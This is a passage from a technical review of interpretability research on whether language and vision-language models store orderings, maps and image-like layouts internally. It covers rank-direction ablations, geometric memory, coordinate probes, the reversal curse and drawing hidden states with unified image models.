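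The result for familiar orderings depends partly on the choice of items. The researchers spaced the items so that Qwen3 32B, one of the models they tested, would be near chance on neighbours and near perfect on pairs six places apart. This spacing can make a distance effect larger, but spacing alone can't create one in a model that is equally good at close and distant comparisons.

The reverse effect in direct answers is weaker evidence for chaining because copying could also produce it. The prompt states the answer for every neighbouring pair, so a model that copied those answers and guessed the rest would score 100% on neighbours and 50% at every other distance. Its accuracy would fall with distance on average, as it does for a model that chains statements. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to compare accuracy only among pairs two or more places apart.

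The written reasoning is more informative. To connect two items four places apart, a model has to combine statements three times. Russin and colleagues found at least 90% of the required combinations within the first 512 tokens of Qwen3 32B's and Qwen2.5 32B's reasoning about new orderings. But the models didn't always take the shortest route. In one example, Qwen3 32B had to decide whether Oklahoma came above Illinois, four places away. It wrote out long rows of states in order and joined them until they included both. The reasoning was therefore step by step, but some of the steps built a simple layout, an ordered row in which two states can be compared by their places.

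In small transformers that the researchers had taught to reason in steps, the effect of distance also depended on the procedure. Distant pairs took more steps with three of the procedures, but slightly fewer with a fourth, which made the models write down each relation they had inferred so far.

Earlier studies had found the ordinary distance effect when language models read an ordering in the prompt. Russin and colleagues cite Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, and Wu and Deng (2025), but don't explain the difference in results. One possible reason is that the ends of the ordering can produce a distance effect on their own, as in the table above. Another is that the models had different prompts or training, as in the experiments with linear rules.

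Russin and colleagues found it surprising that language models show the reverse effect at all. The argument about effort assumes that a system can skip statements it doesn't need, but a transformer processes the whole prompt before it answers, so it could rank all the items along the way. They suggest that a transformer's fixed number of layers may be too few for this, or that the skill is hard to learn. Either way, a layout should make unstated relations available without extra steps, and these models apparently didn't have one that was good enough to use for new orderings.

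Experiments with small transformers show when each kind of inference develops. The researchers trained the models on 100 orderings of the same items and varied how often each ordering appeared. When a few orderings dominated, the models recalled those well but did poorly with new ones. When all the orderings were about equally common, the models could work out new orderings from the prompt but recalled the training orderings poorly. Across a broad range between these extremes, they did both well.

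### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

A familiar ordering can make language models less accurate on a new one that contradicts it. Russin and colleagues gave models statements that either matched the real order or reversed it, for example by putting New Mexico above California in population, and told them to rely only on those statements. The models' direct answers were still more accurate with the real order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject.

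Letting the models reason for up to 1,024 tokens raised accuracy on reversed orderings by at least 10 percentage points over direct answers in 89 of the 110 combinations. But prior knowledge sometimes entered the reasoning too. Qwen2.5 32B got one question wrong because it joined two chains with "Texas > Kansas", which is true of the real populations but wasn't in the prompt.

The researchers saw the same conflict in 99 people who compared animals by weight according to written statements. For 49 people the statements were true, and for the other 50 they put the animals in a shuffled order. The median response time was 1.9 seconds with true statements and 10.3 seconds with shuffled ones. People in the shuffled group were also less accurate when the right answer contradicted the animals' real weights:

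| Shuffled statements | Neighbours | Two to six places apart |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer agrees with real weights | 95% | 83–87% |
| Right answer contradicts real weights | 76% | 56–61% |

Most of the drop in accuracy is between neighbours, whose order people could read off the screen, and pairs two places apart. Response times increased with distance, so they are better evidence that people worked through the statements.

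### Erasing ranks and removing heads in Qwen3 32B

If familiar orderings depend on stored ranks and new ones on rereading the prompt, it should be possible to damage either ability without the other. Russin and colleagues tried this in Qwen3 32B. First they looked for a *rank direction*, a direction in the hidden states that encodes the items' familiar order, at every layer. For US states, they found it from the hidden states for all 50 states and their order by population. They could then change an item's position *a* along this direction:

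```
new a = g × a        g = 1: unchanged    g = 0: erased    g = −1: reversed
```

They made the change wherever an item appeared, including in the model's own reasoning.

They also identified *context-reading heads*, the attention heads that took the most information from the relevant statements in the prompt while the model combined statements in its reasoning. They removed 32 of the model's 4,096 heads by replacing each head's output with its average. As controls, they erased a random direction and removed 32 random heads from outside the top 64.

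| Change to Qwen3 32B | Familiar orderings, answered directly | New or reversed orderings, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank direction erased | Less accurate | Little change |
| Context-reading heads removed | Little change | Less accurate |
| Random direction erased | Little change | Little change |
| Random heads removed | Little change | Little change |

Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, and it appeared for US states, countries and cities. It is stronger evidence than damage to a single ability, because any damage often affects the harder task first. The controls make it unlikely that every change of this size does harm. However, the researchers tried only one random set of heads, and each accuracy is based on at most 90 questions, so small effects would be hard to detect.

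The experiment's design also partly explains this pattern. The questions about familiar orderings came without statements, so the heads that attend to statements had nothing relevant to attend to, and removing those heads was unlikely to do much harm. The failure of reasoning when they are removed does show that the model needs to go back to the statements while it reasons, and can't rely on an ordering it formed when it first read them.

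Erasing the rank direction also can't show that the model has no line for a new ordering, because that direction encodes the real order of the states by population. If the model arranged people by height along another direction, erasing the population direction would leave that arrangement intact. In Ransome's work on grids of words, the same words lay along almost entirely different directions when their places on the grid changed. To rule out a line for the new ordering, researchers would have to look for a direction that encodes the order in the prompt and erase it.

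The other changes to the rank direction also affected small and large models differently. In the small transformers, reversing the positions pushed accuracy on a familiar ordering below chance and reversed the distance effect. When the researchers gave the items positions from an unrelated ordering, the answers shifted towards that ordering. This is what should happen if a model compares positions. In Qwen3 32B, reversing the positions didn't push accuracy below chance, and new positions shifted the answers only slightly.

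Qwen3 32B therefore needs information along the rank direction to compare familiar items, but it probably doesn't just check which item is further along it. The model may also store the order in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. If so, changing its activations only along that direction would leave it with conflicting information, and Russin and colleagues suggest that any kind of conflict makes this model more likely to guess. The results from the small transformers are much stronger evidence that orderings are stored as positions on a line.

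### One number for each item

Even a clear line is only a very simple spatial layout. It gives each item a single number, which need not have anything to do with space. Animal researchers have long argued about this. A pigeon could value each symbol by how often it led to food, then choose the symbol with the higher value. It would be right more often when the values were further apart, so it would show a distance effect without imagining the symbols in a row.

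Animals may use both methods. According to Drake University's *relational learning*, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, impaired transitive inference only in pigeons that weren't relying on such values. The same page describes work suggesting that some animals arrange items along a mental line.

A language model that compares countries by population could likewise represent roughly how many people live in each. It would then confuse countries of similar size more often, which is a distance effect. These estimates fit the definition of a spatial layout, since their positions on a line determine the relations, but so would estimates of loudness or price. Representing objects on a table takes two coordinates, because the cup can be both left of the plate and behind it, and whether it is closer to the plate or to the fork depends on both coordinates together.

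Russin and colleagues say that orderings in two or more dimensions may be necessary to tell simple values from a richer representation of relations. Two separate directions wouldn't be enough. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Singh found almost perpendicular directions for the order of digits, months and sizes, but nothing suggests that the model combines them into a map. A better test would be to tell a model how far east and north several towns are, then ask which of two towns is closer to a third. If changing only a town's position along the model's internal east–west direction altered the answers about distance by the right amount, the model would be using the two numbers as coordinates.

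## Do the weights store separate facts or a map of how they relate?

A language model's knowledge that Paris is north of Marseille comes from its weights. The weights could store this as one of many separate facts, or they could store a position for each city, from which the relation follows. The rank direction in Qwen3 32B doesn't settle this, because it is in the model's hidden states, and a layout there doesn't show how the weights produced it.

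### A lookup table and a map

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare two ways of storing very simple facts, links between pairs of items. Suppose a model learns during training that A is next to B, B is next to C, and C is next to D. Its weights include an embedding *e* for each item. When the model reads one item, it gives every item a score, and the neighbours should score highest. Either of these formulas can produce such scores:

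```
lookup table:   score(u, v) = e(u)ᵀ W e(v)
                W = sum of e(a) e(b)ᵀ over all neighbours a and b

map:            score(u, v) = e(u) · e(v)
```

Noroozizadeh and colleagues call storing separate facts *associative memory*. The embeddings are arbitrary labels, nearly at right angles to each other, and a separate matrix *W* stores the links. They call storing a map *geometric memory*. It has no such matrix, so the arrangement of the embeddings must encode the links.

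For the chain, the simplest labels are (1, 0, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0, 0) for B and so on. *W* is then a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. A and B score 1, but A and C score 0, as do A and D, so the scores don't show that C is closer to A than D is. To find that out, a process has to look up A's neighbour, then that item's neighbour, and so on.

To make a map, we can give each item a single number and choose the numbers so that neighbours differ as little as possible. The numbers have to add up to zero and their squares to 1, since otherwise every item could have the same number. The best choice is:

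```
A  0.65      B  0.27      C  −0.27      D  −0.65
```

Mathematicians call this the first non-constant eigenvector of the chain's Laplacian, a matrix that records which items are neighbours and how many neighbours each has. Multiplying the numbers gives the scores for the map:

| | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.43 |

The map's scores fall with every step away from A, even though A never appeared with C or D in training. However, the map is less exact. B and C are neighbours but score only −0.07, and A scores highest with itself.

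Storing links in the embeddings doesn't guarantee this kind of overview. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention an arrangement in which each item shares a 1 with its neighbours:

```
A (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)    B (0, 1, 1, 0, 0)    C (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)    D (0, 0, 0, 1, 1)
```

Neighbours score 1 and all other pairs score 0, as in the table, so this is a list of links in geometric form. A plot of it could still look like a map, because the plotting method can add an overall order. The researchers therefore need to compare distant pairs too, as with word grids in a prompt.

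### Finding the start of a path

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the two kinds of storage with *path-star graphs*, in which thousands of separate paths lead away from one central node. The nodes were meaningless numbers. Given the last node of a path, the model had to output the first node after the centre. The researchers trained small models from scratch, mainly a 12-layer transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

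In the main experiments, the models trained on every link in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained on the right answer to the question. The remaining paths shared only the central node with these, so the models had trained on their links one at a time but never on their two ends together. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, both architectures predicted the first node of these unseen paths with accuracy as high as 100%, whereas a guess among 10,000 paths would almost never be right.

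If the weights stored the graph as a lookup table, the model would have to trace the path back one node at a time, for up to ten steps, without outputting the intermediate steps. Training gives it no feedback on those steps, so this should be very hard to learn. When the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights, similar transformers do no better than chance, even with 20 or fewer paths.

The researchers also froze the transformer's embeddings at their random starting values, so it couldn't arrange them into a map. The model still hadn't learnt the task after 50,000 passes through the training data. They call this preliminary evidence that a lookup table isn't enough.

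In the models that succeeded, the embeddings of an unseen path's first and last nodes were closer to each other than to those of other paths. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on single links, more strongly in Mamba than in the transformer. A model trained first on links alone could then learn the path question and reach high accuracy on unseen paths, but its accuracy soon fell.

However, the model can solve this task without a full map. If all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings, it only has to find the neighbour of the centre that belongs to the same group, and doesn't need to know the nodes' order along the path. The smaller graphs are better evidence that the embeddings encode distance. On a ring of 15 nodes, the embeddings of two nodes were gradually less similar the farther apart they were around the ring, although the model had trained only on neighbours.

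### Why does a map form at all?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried to explain why the models form a map when a lookup table would also fit the training data. They found evidence against four explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Questions about whole paths force the model to form a map | A map also forms when the model trains only on single links |
| The model has no room for a table | The same small models can memorise every link with frozen embeddings |
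| A table takes longer to learn | On a tiny graph, a table took 2 training steps and a map about 100 |
| A map takes less space | On graphs with few links per node, both need similar amounts |

The speed comparison depends on the settings. The table formed in two steps when each embedding had 512 numbers and the learning rate was high, but took roughly 500 steps with 32 numbers and a lower rate. The result shows that a model can form a map even when a table is much easier to learn, but not that tables always form faster.

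Whether a table or a map takes less space also depends on whether the model has to store links in one direction or both. By the researchers' formulas, a table for the 15-node ring takes about 59 bits for one direction and 117 for both, while a two-dimensional map takes about 87. A general preference for compact solutions therefore can't explain the map.

They made some progress with a simpler model, which has embeddings but no layers in between and so cannot hold an ordinary lookup table. Training gradually removed the directions along which neighbours differ most and kept the smoothest ones, like the single direction in the A–D example. The smooth directions describe the graph as a whole. This happened even when the embeddings had far more dimensions than the graph had nodes. But the result doesn't explain why a deeper model, which could use a table, forms a map.

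A deeper model doesn't always form a map, and the storage format depends partly on the training settings. When the initial random embeddings were larger and the learning rate was low, a small network stored the 15-node ring purely as a table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made the storage more map-like. In Singh's experiments, items never lined up without weight decay, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a map could form without it if the embeddings started small. They say it is far from clear whether their results extend to natural language.

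### The coordinates of real places

The best-known evidence for a map in pretrained models comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). They gave Llama 2 models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden state of each name's last token. On held-out places, R squared was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. For places in New York City, it was only 0.36 for the largest model.

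Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the model might know only which country a place is in. A probe could then combine separate facts like this:

```
estimated latitude =  43 × (in Italy)  +  62 × (in Norway)  +  ...
```

Each term in brackets is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. The probe learns the latitudes from its own training data, so the model doesn't need to contain a map.

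To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe. The estimates got worse but remained much better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a map, and noted that smaller or larger regions, such as provinces and continents, could still explain the result.

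They also switched off individual neurons whose activity tracked location. For one of these neurons, they listed the ten passages in which the model's predictions worsened most. In five of them, the next word was "Europe". The neuron affects the model's predictions, but the same result could occur if it mainly marked places as European.

### How much geography is in word statistics?

Nearby places often appear in the same texts, alongside the same languages, foods and rivers. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods, give each word one fixed vector based only on the words that occur near it. If their vectors contain as much geography as a language model's hidden states, a successful probe isn't evidence that the model has worked out a map. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* reported in 2021 that Word2Vec often predicted coordinates better than BERT and GPT-2. Gurnee and Tegmark replied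 that such work had used only small models and a few hundred well-known cities.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the comparison with Gurnee and Tegmark's own places. He also included vectors that belong to a particular Wikipedia article instead of a word, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different ones. These are the results for places that have such a vector:

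| | R squared (latitude, longitude) | Order within countries, correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

Llama did better than any of the fixed vectors, but most of its advantage over word vectors came from putting places in the right country. Giving every place its country's average coordinates would produce an R squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama's probe. A high score on a world map is therefore poor evidence that the model represents where places are within a country.

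When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probes' training data, the probes for all the models and fixed vectors did worse there than always guessing the average. A probe that had found one direction for longitude everywhere should have worked at least roughly on the missing continent.

Another of his results weakens the country explanation. He removed everything in Llama's hidden states that a linear method could predict from a place's country. A new probe could no longer locate places on the world map, but its estimates still correlated at about 0.55 with the places' true order within countries. After he also removed what word vectors could predict, the correlations were 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. Llama evidently encodes more about a place's location than its country, and word vectors explain only part of this extra information. The rest could be coordinates or facts about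 smaller regions.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* how word statistics can produce a map. They assume that how often two place names occur together, adjusted for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places. They prove that, for evenly spaced items, the word vectors then follow smooth waves across space, and the longest waves account for the most variation. The numbers for A, B, C and D above also follow a smooth wave, half of a cosine. A linear probe can estimate coordinates from a few such waves.

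Researchers calculated the patterns that distance alone would produce for the 48 contiguous US states. The main patterns in word vectors and in a language model's hidden states looked similar. The effect doesn't depend on the names occurring together. Word vectors still arranged the months in a circle after the researchers removed all the statistics about pairs of months, because words like "ski" are more common near "December" than near "August".

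Word statistics can also produce arrangements that aren't spatial. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies a similar theory to categories, starting from the observation that words close together in a category tree tend to occur together more often.

These findings weaken the claim that a successful probe shows a model has gone beyond word statistics. They don't show that language models lack an internal map, and Barenholtz doesn't conclude that they do. Vectors arranged by word statistics can still be a spatial layout if the model compares their positions. To determine the format, researchers would have to change a city's encoded position and check its relations to other cities, which neither Barenholtz nor Gurnee and Tegmark did.

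### Which results come from the weights?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found their maps in the embeddings, which are weights. Word2Vec and GloVe vectors are also learned weights, and Karkada and colleagues compared such vectors with hidden states from a language model. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes on hidden states, then searched for neurons whose input or output weights aligned with the directions the probes had found.

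Barenholtz mainly used hidden states too, but he also tested Llama's token embeddings before any layer had processed them. Averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens gave an R squared of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as ordinary word vectors. After the layers had processed the names, both scores were 0.88. Llama's embeddings therefore contain only a rough outline of the world, and its layers add the rest.

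We don't know how the weights in those layers store this information. The layers could look up separate facts about Marseille, such as that it is in France and on the Mediterranean, and add each to the hidden state. A probe could combine these facts into a good estimate of the city's coordinates, so the hidden states could look like a map even if the weights stored only a list of facts.

### The reversal curse

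A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which researchers call the *reversal curse*. For example, a model that learns from its training text that Anna Reyes composed the song "Tidewater" may not be able to name the composer of "Tidewater". The reversal curse applies to facts learned in training, not facts in the prompt.

The reversal curse fits a lookup table better than a map. A lookup table has separate entries for A to B and B to A. In the map, both directions have the same score because *e*(A) · *e*(B) equals *e*(B) · *e*(A), so a model that stored facts this way should learn both directions when it learns one.

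The path-star experiments complicate this argument. On large graphs, a transformer trained only on links leading away from the centre did poorly on paths in both directions. On tiny graphs, however, models formed a map even when trained on each link in only one direction. A model could therefore have a map and still fail to retrieve a reversed fact from it. Some models also use different vectors for the token they read and the token they predict, so their scores can differ between directions even if they don't store facts in a lookup table.

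In 2026, Noroozizadeh and colleagues still describe the reversal curse as a well-known failure, and they suggest re-examining existing theories of it in light of geometric memory. Researchers have reduced it by adding reversed or reordered copies of the training text. But this gives the model the missing fact directly, so success after such training doesn't show that the model uses a map, because it could have stored each direction as a separate fact.

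### Changing or adding a fact

The two kinds of storage should also respond differently to editing. To make A and D neighbours in the chain, an editor would add a new entry for the pair to the lookup table, and nothing else would change. In the one-dimensional map, the editor could move D from −0.65 to 0.65. This would raise the score for A and D from −0.43 to 0.43, but it would also lower the score for C and D from 0.18 to −0.18, although they should still be neighbours.

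If single facts can be edited without side effects, that would therefore be evidence for a table, while widespread side effects would be evidence for a map. Neither result would be conclusive, because a map with many dimensions may let an editor change one relation without disturbing the others much, and changing one entry in a table can affect any answer the model derives from it.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite work by Nishi and colleagues, who found that editing knowledge became difficult in models that had memorised ring-shaped graphs. Noroozizadeh's team suspects that geometric memory makes facts harder to change because the model doesn't store them separately, but they didn't test this and call it an important open problem. When Sakata and colleagues edited hidden states, the region and continent often changed along with the country, but these edits left the weights unchanged.

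Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether a model can add new places to an existing map. He trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number. The questions covered seven kinds of geometric relation, such as distances, angles and whether two lines between cities cross. The models never received coordinates. After a model trained on all seven kinds, a plot of the first principal components of its hidden states showed a recognisable map of the world.

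Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained this model further on 100,000 examples that included them, all of one kind of question. After learning the cities through distances, the model could use them only in questions about distance. Distances to enough known cities determine exactly where a new city is, so if the model had used them to place the new cities on its map, it should have been able to answer the other kinds of question about them. When it learnt the cities through angles instead, it improved on all the other kinds of question too.

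Park suggests that the map may be less unified than it looks, or that further training may not change it correctly. In either case, we can't predict how a model will store the next fact it learns just from finding a map in it.

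## Do models that handle pictures reason with images?

A *vision-language model* accepts pictures as well as text, so it starts with an image-like array, which a model trained only on text would have to build out of words. Vision-language models are therefore the current models most likely to have a pictorial format, if any do. Whether they do depends on how far the model preserves the array and on whether later computation uses it as an image.

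### How a picture becomes tokens

Most vision-language models have three parts. A *vision encoder*, usually a transformer, cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each. An adapter converts these vectors to the length the language model uses, and the language model combines them with the text. In Llama 3.2 11B, the encoder cuts a 560-by-560-pixel picture into a 40-by-40 grid of squares, each with a vector of 1,280 numbers.

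In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the converted vectors become *image tokens* in the prompt and pass through the same layers as the words. Llama 3.2 keeps the picture's vectors outside the language model, and every fourth layer adds information from them to the text tokens.

A *unified model* can also produce pictures. Liquid and Janus-Pro generate a picture as they generate text, one token at a time, choosing each token from a fixed set of codes for small pieces of an image. Liquid uses 1,024 codes for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Other unified models, such as BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0, start from random noise and remove it in a few dozen steps, guided by the hidden states of the written request.

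At first, the grid of vectors fits the definition of a pictorial format quite well, because each vector stands for one square of the picture. But the encoder's attention heads soon mix information between squares. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, measured this with simple scatter plots of up to 16 coloured shapes. They ran a model on two plots and copied only the vectors at the shapes' places from one run into the other. Copying them before the first layer always changed the answer to match the other plot, because it amounts to editing the picture. In deeper layers this worked less well, and copying all of a layer's vectors worked better than copying only those at the shapes' places or only the rest. The information had spread across the grid, so parts of the grid already matched parts of the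 scene less closely before the language model received anything.

### What is left in the language model

Tartaglini and colleagues also trained linear probes to read each shape's coordinates. In the vision encoders of Llama 3.2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, the probes got every test position right. In the language part of LLaVA-OneVision, the probe score dropped sharply and never recovered. In Llama 3.2's, it rose after the first layer that takes in the picture but stayed below the encoder's score, and in InternVL3's it remained fairly high.

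The drop in LLaVA-OneVision may not reflect an early loss of pictorial detail. The probes for the language part read the tokens of the written question, so they measured how much information had moved from the image tokens to those tokens. The model could keep the rest at its image tokens for later use. Finding position information is also a poor test of pictorial format, because a list of coordinates would contain it too.

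Studies of image tokens suggest that some of the array lasts much longer. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) converted the hidden states of LLaVA 1.5's image tokens into words. In the late layers, the words described the object in each token's square of the image, and the match was best around layer 26 of 33. The cells of the array still stood for parts of the scene, but their contents had become more like labels, such as "dog" or "grass". A grid of such labels records where things are, but not necessarily how they look.

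Information about objects' outlines may fade sooner. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) used probes to mark which parts of a picture belonged to an object. Their performance improved with each layer up to layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. The earliest layers seem to matter little to the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports that models kept over 90% of their usual performance when the first six language layers had no access to the picture.

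Models may also use a picture differently depending on the question. When Tartaglini and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates as text, the models answered simple questions about a few shapes much better. But the coordinates made their answers worse on plots with 16 to 128 points, where the questions were about correlations, clusters and other overall patterns. Perhaps the models get such patterns from the picture in a form that a list of positions can't replace. A long list of numbers could also just be distracting.

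### A good layout and poor answers

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests whether models judge a scene by its actual layout or by how it looks in the flat picture. Each computer-generated scene shows four to eight simple solids, such as cubes and cones, on a floor, and the model judges whether a statement about them is true or false. In one scene, a cube looks too wide to fit through the gap between two other objects because it is nearer the camera. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap is only 60, but on the floor the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit. Dan balanced the statements so that a simple visual cue, such as width in pixels, gives the right answer exactly half the time.

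Three closed models gave these results on scenes of medium difficulty:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the cue is right | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the cue is wrong | 75% | 61% | 69% |
| Accuracy with floor coordinates and definitions instead of the picture | 99% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Depth in the model's own map, relative to width (true layout = 1) | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

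For the last row, the models used the picture to give each object's position on a map seen from above. Copying positions directly from the picture would give 0.61, the same as GPT-5.5's maps.

GPT-5.5 would make the same mistakes whether it stored the scene as a picture or as a list of pixel positions. When Dan removed the picture and supplied only its measurements as text, the three models were still 12 to 19 points more accurate when the cue was right, so mistakes that follow the picture don't require a pictorial format. The maps also didn't predict the answers well. When the cue was wrong on statements about fitting through a gap, the accuracy of a model's map had little to do with the accuracy of its answer.

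To look inside, Dan used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which have one image token for every 32-by-32-pixel square. For each of about 7,000 objects, he averaged the hidden states of the image tokens that covered it and trained a linear probe to predict where it stood on the floor. He then judged the same statements from the layout that the probe recovered and from the map that the model wrote:

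| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R squared of the probe for depth | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Statements right, using the probe's layout | 80% | 71% |
| Statements right, model's own answers | 62% | 63% |
| Statements right, using the model's map | 32% | 38% |
| Depth in the model's map, relative to width | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The maps score below the 50% expected from guessing partly because Dan counted borderline cases as wrong.

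The hidden states clearly contain the information needed for a good layout, but this doesn't show that the models had computed one. The probe learned from the true positions, and Dan had specified which tokens belonged to each object. On a flat floor, an object's height in the picture gives a lot of information about its depth. The same kind of probe, given only exact pixel measurements, had an R squared of 0.87 and got 88% of the statements right. The hidden states therefore needn't contain anything beyond what the picture provides.

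The poor answers don't prove that the models ignored a good layout either. When Dan gave them the floor coordinates as text, they got only 53% and 56% of the statements right, so they may be bad at judging these relations in any form. He also edited the hidden states to swap the depths of two objects. At layer 12, a swap four times the natural size changed 7 to 9% of the answers about which was closer, compared with 2 to 3% for random edits. The models evidently make some use of this information, but depth and height in the picture are so closely correlated in these scenes that the edit can't show which one they used.

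In the 4B model, a probe could read an object's depth from the token for its name almost as well as from its image tokens, with an R squared of 0.88. So the sharp drop in LLaVA-OneVision does not occur in all vision-language models.

### Drawing a hidden state

Unified models let researchers turn a hidden state into a picture. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, asked six such models questions like "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The answer, Africa, depends on an elephant that neither the question nor the answer mentions. They then replaced the hidden state for "thing" in a new request, "a photo of a thing", with the hidden state for "animal" from the question. The model's own image generator drew an elephant.

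The hidden state often comes from a different layer from the one it goes into, so they adjusted it first:

```
x      =  h − average hidden state at the layer h comes from
new h  =  average at the drawing layer  +  s × (x, rescaled to length 1)
```

The rescaling also gives each number in *x* the spread it normally has at the drawing layer, and *s* is the usual distance from the average there. The researchers calculated these quantities from unrelated texts, so they didn't have to train anything on pictures. They drew each state three times from different random noise and had three other AI models identify the main subject of each drawing. A state counted as a success if at least two of its drawings showed the right object according to at least two of those models.

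They compared the drawings with two ways of reading the same states as text. The *logit lens* applies the model's final word-prediction step directly to an earlier hidden state. The *J-lens* first estimates how the later layers would transform the state. Either counted as a success if the object's name was among the ten most likely words. The table shows how often each method found the unnamed object, using only questions that the model had answered correctly:

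| | BAGEL | Show-o2 | SenseNova-U1 | HunyuanImage-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last word of the description** | | | | |
| Drawing | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 14 | 8 of 12 |
| Logit lens | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 12 |
| J-lens | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 14 | Not tested |
| **Best later token** | | | | |
| Drawing | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 14 | 1 of 12 |
| Logit lens | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 13 of 14 | 8 of 12 |
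| J-lens | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 14 | Not tested |

Drawing worked less well on a larger set of new questions. The right object appeared for 10 of 35 questions in BAGEL, 15 of 30 in Show-o2 and 8 of 39 in SenseNova-U1. The total, 33 of 104, is still far more than the 3 of 104 that Braun and colleagues got by drawing the word alone, without its hidden state.

In a stricter test, two descriptions ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and for a tree, and both drawings had to be right. Four models managed this for only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, and only Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 clearly did better than chance. They did much better with words that have two meanings, such as "seal", for which the drawings showed both meanings in 12.5 to 15 cases out of 20. (A word got half a point if this worked in only one of two sentence orders.)

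At the last word of the description, the drawings did far better than the text readouts, though neither method was consistently better at later tokens. The result at the last word may not mean that these states are more like pictures than words, because the comparison favours the drawings. An image generator does much more computation on a state, whereas the logit lens reads it directly. The judges also chose from a few options, while the text readouts had to pick the name out of the whole vocabulary. A fairer test would insert the state into a text prompt that asks the model to name the object.

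### Was it a picture before the model drew it?

An image generator can draw an elephant from the typed word "elephant", so a hidden state only has to identify the animal for the generator to draw one. The generator can supply the ears, the pose and the background from its training. If the state were pictorial, it should fix at least some of these details, and they should stay the same when the generator draws from the same state with different noise. The judges checked only the main subject, so the results don't show whether any details stay the same.

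A further experiment by Braun and colleagues suggests that some of these states are not complete pictures. They paired texts such as "The car was painted bright red. Later I looked at it" with versions that gave a different colour or pattern. A picture of the car would normally show its colour, but when the models drew the state for "it" alone, none produced the right object in the right colour for both texts of any pair.

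The researchers then copied the states for "red" and "it" into separate places in "a photo of a plain thing". Show-o2 now got both texts right for 5 of 8 new pairs, HunyuanImage-3.0 for 3 of 7, SenseNova-U1 for 1 of 7 and BAGEL for none. Replacing Show-o2's state for "it" with one from a text about another object changed the object in 13 of 16 drawings. Replacing the state for the colour or pattern worked for only 3 of 8 pairs. The object and its colour therefore behave somewhat like the parts of a statement in Show-o2, in that they can be recombined. This isn't proof, because the state for "it" may contain the colour in a form that the generator can't draw.

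Finally, the researchers tested whether the drawable information affects the answers. In one story, someone puts a slice of white bread in a toaster, and the model has to say whether the bread is now white or brown. The researchers trained small additions to the model's weights until the hidden state for "bread" produced a picture of toast, without training the model on the answer. On the 80 stories used for training, Show-o2's score rose from 36% to 50% correct. When the target pictures showed the wrong outcome, its score was 35%. HunyuanImage-3.0 improved from 40% to 51%, but training on wrong pictures also raised its score to 48%, so most of its improvement probably didn't depend on the pictures being correct.

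Next, they trained Show-o2 in the same way on a second set of 56 stories, then copied hidden states from the trained model into the original one while it answered questions about those stories. Copying the states for the object's word at every layer raised the number of correct answers from 41 to between 47 and 49. These states therefore influence the answer, but copying whole vectors also copies any non-visual information they contain. Copying only the state at layer 27, the layer used for drawing, gave 40 correct answers. Layer 27 is Show-o2's last layer, so little computation remains that could use the change. The improvement therefore came from earlier states of the word, not from the state that produces the picture.

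### Giving models image-like steps

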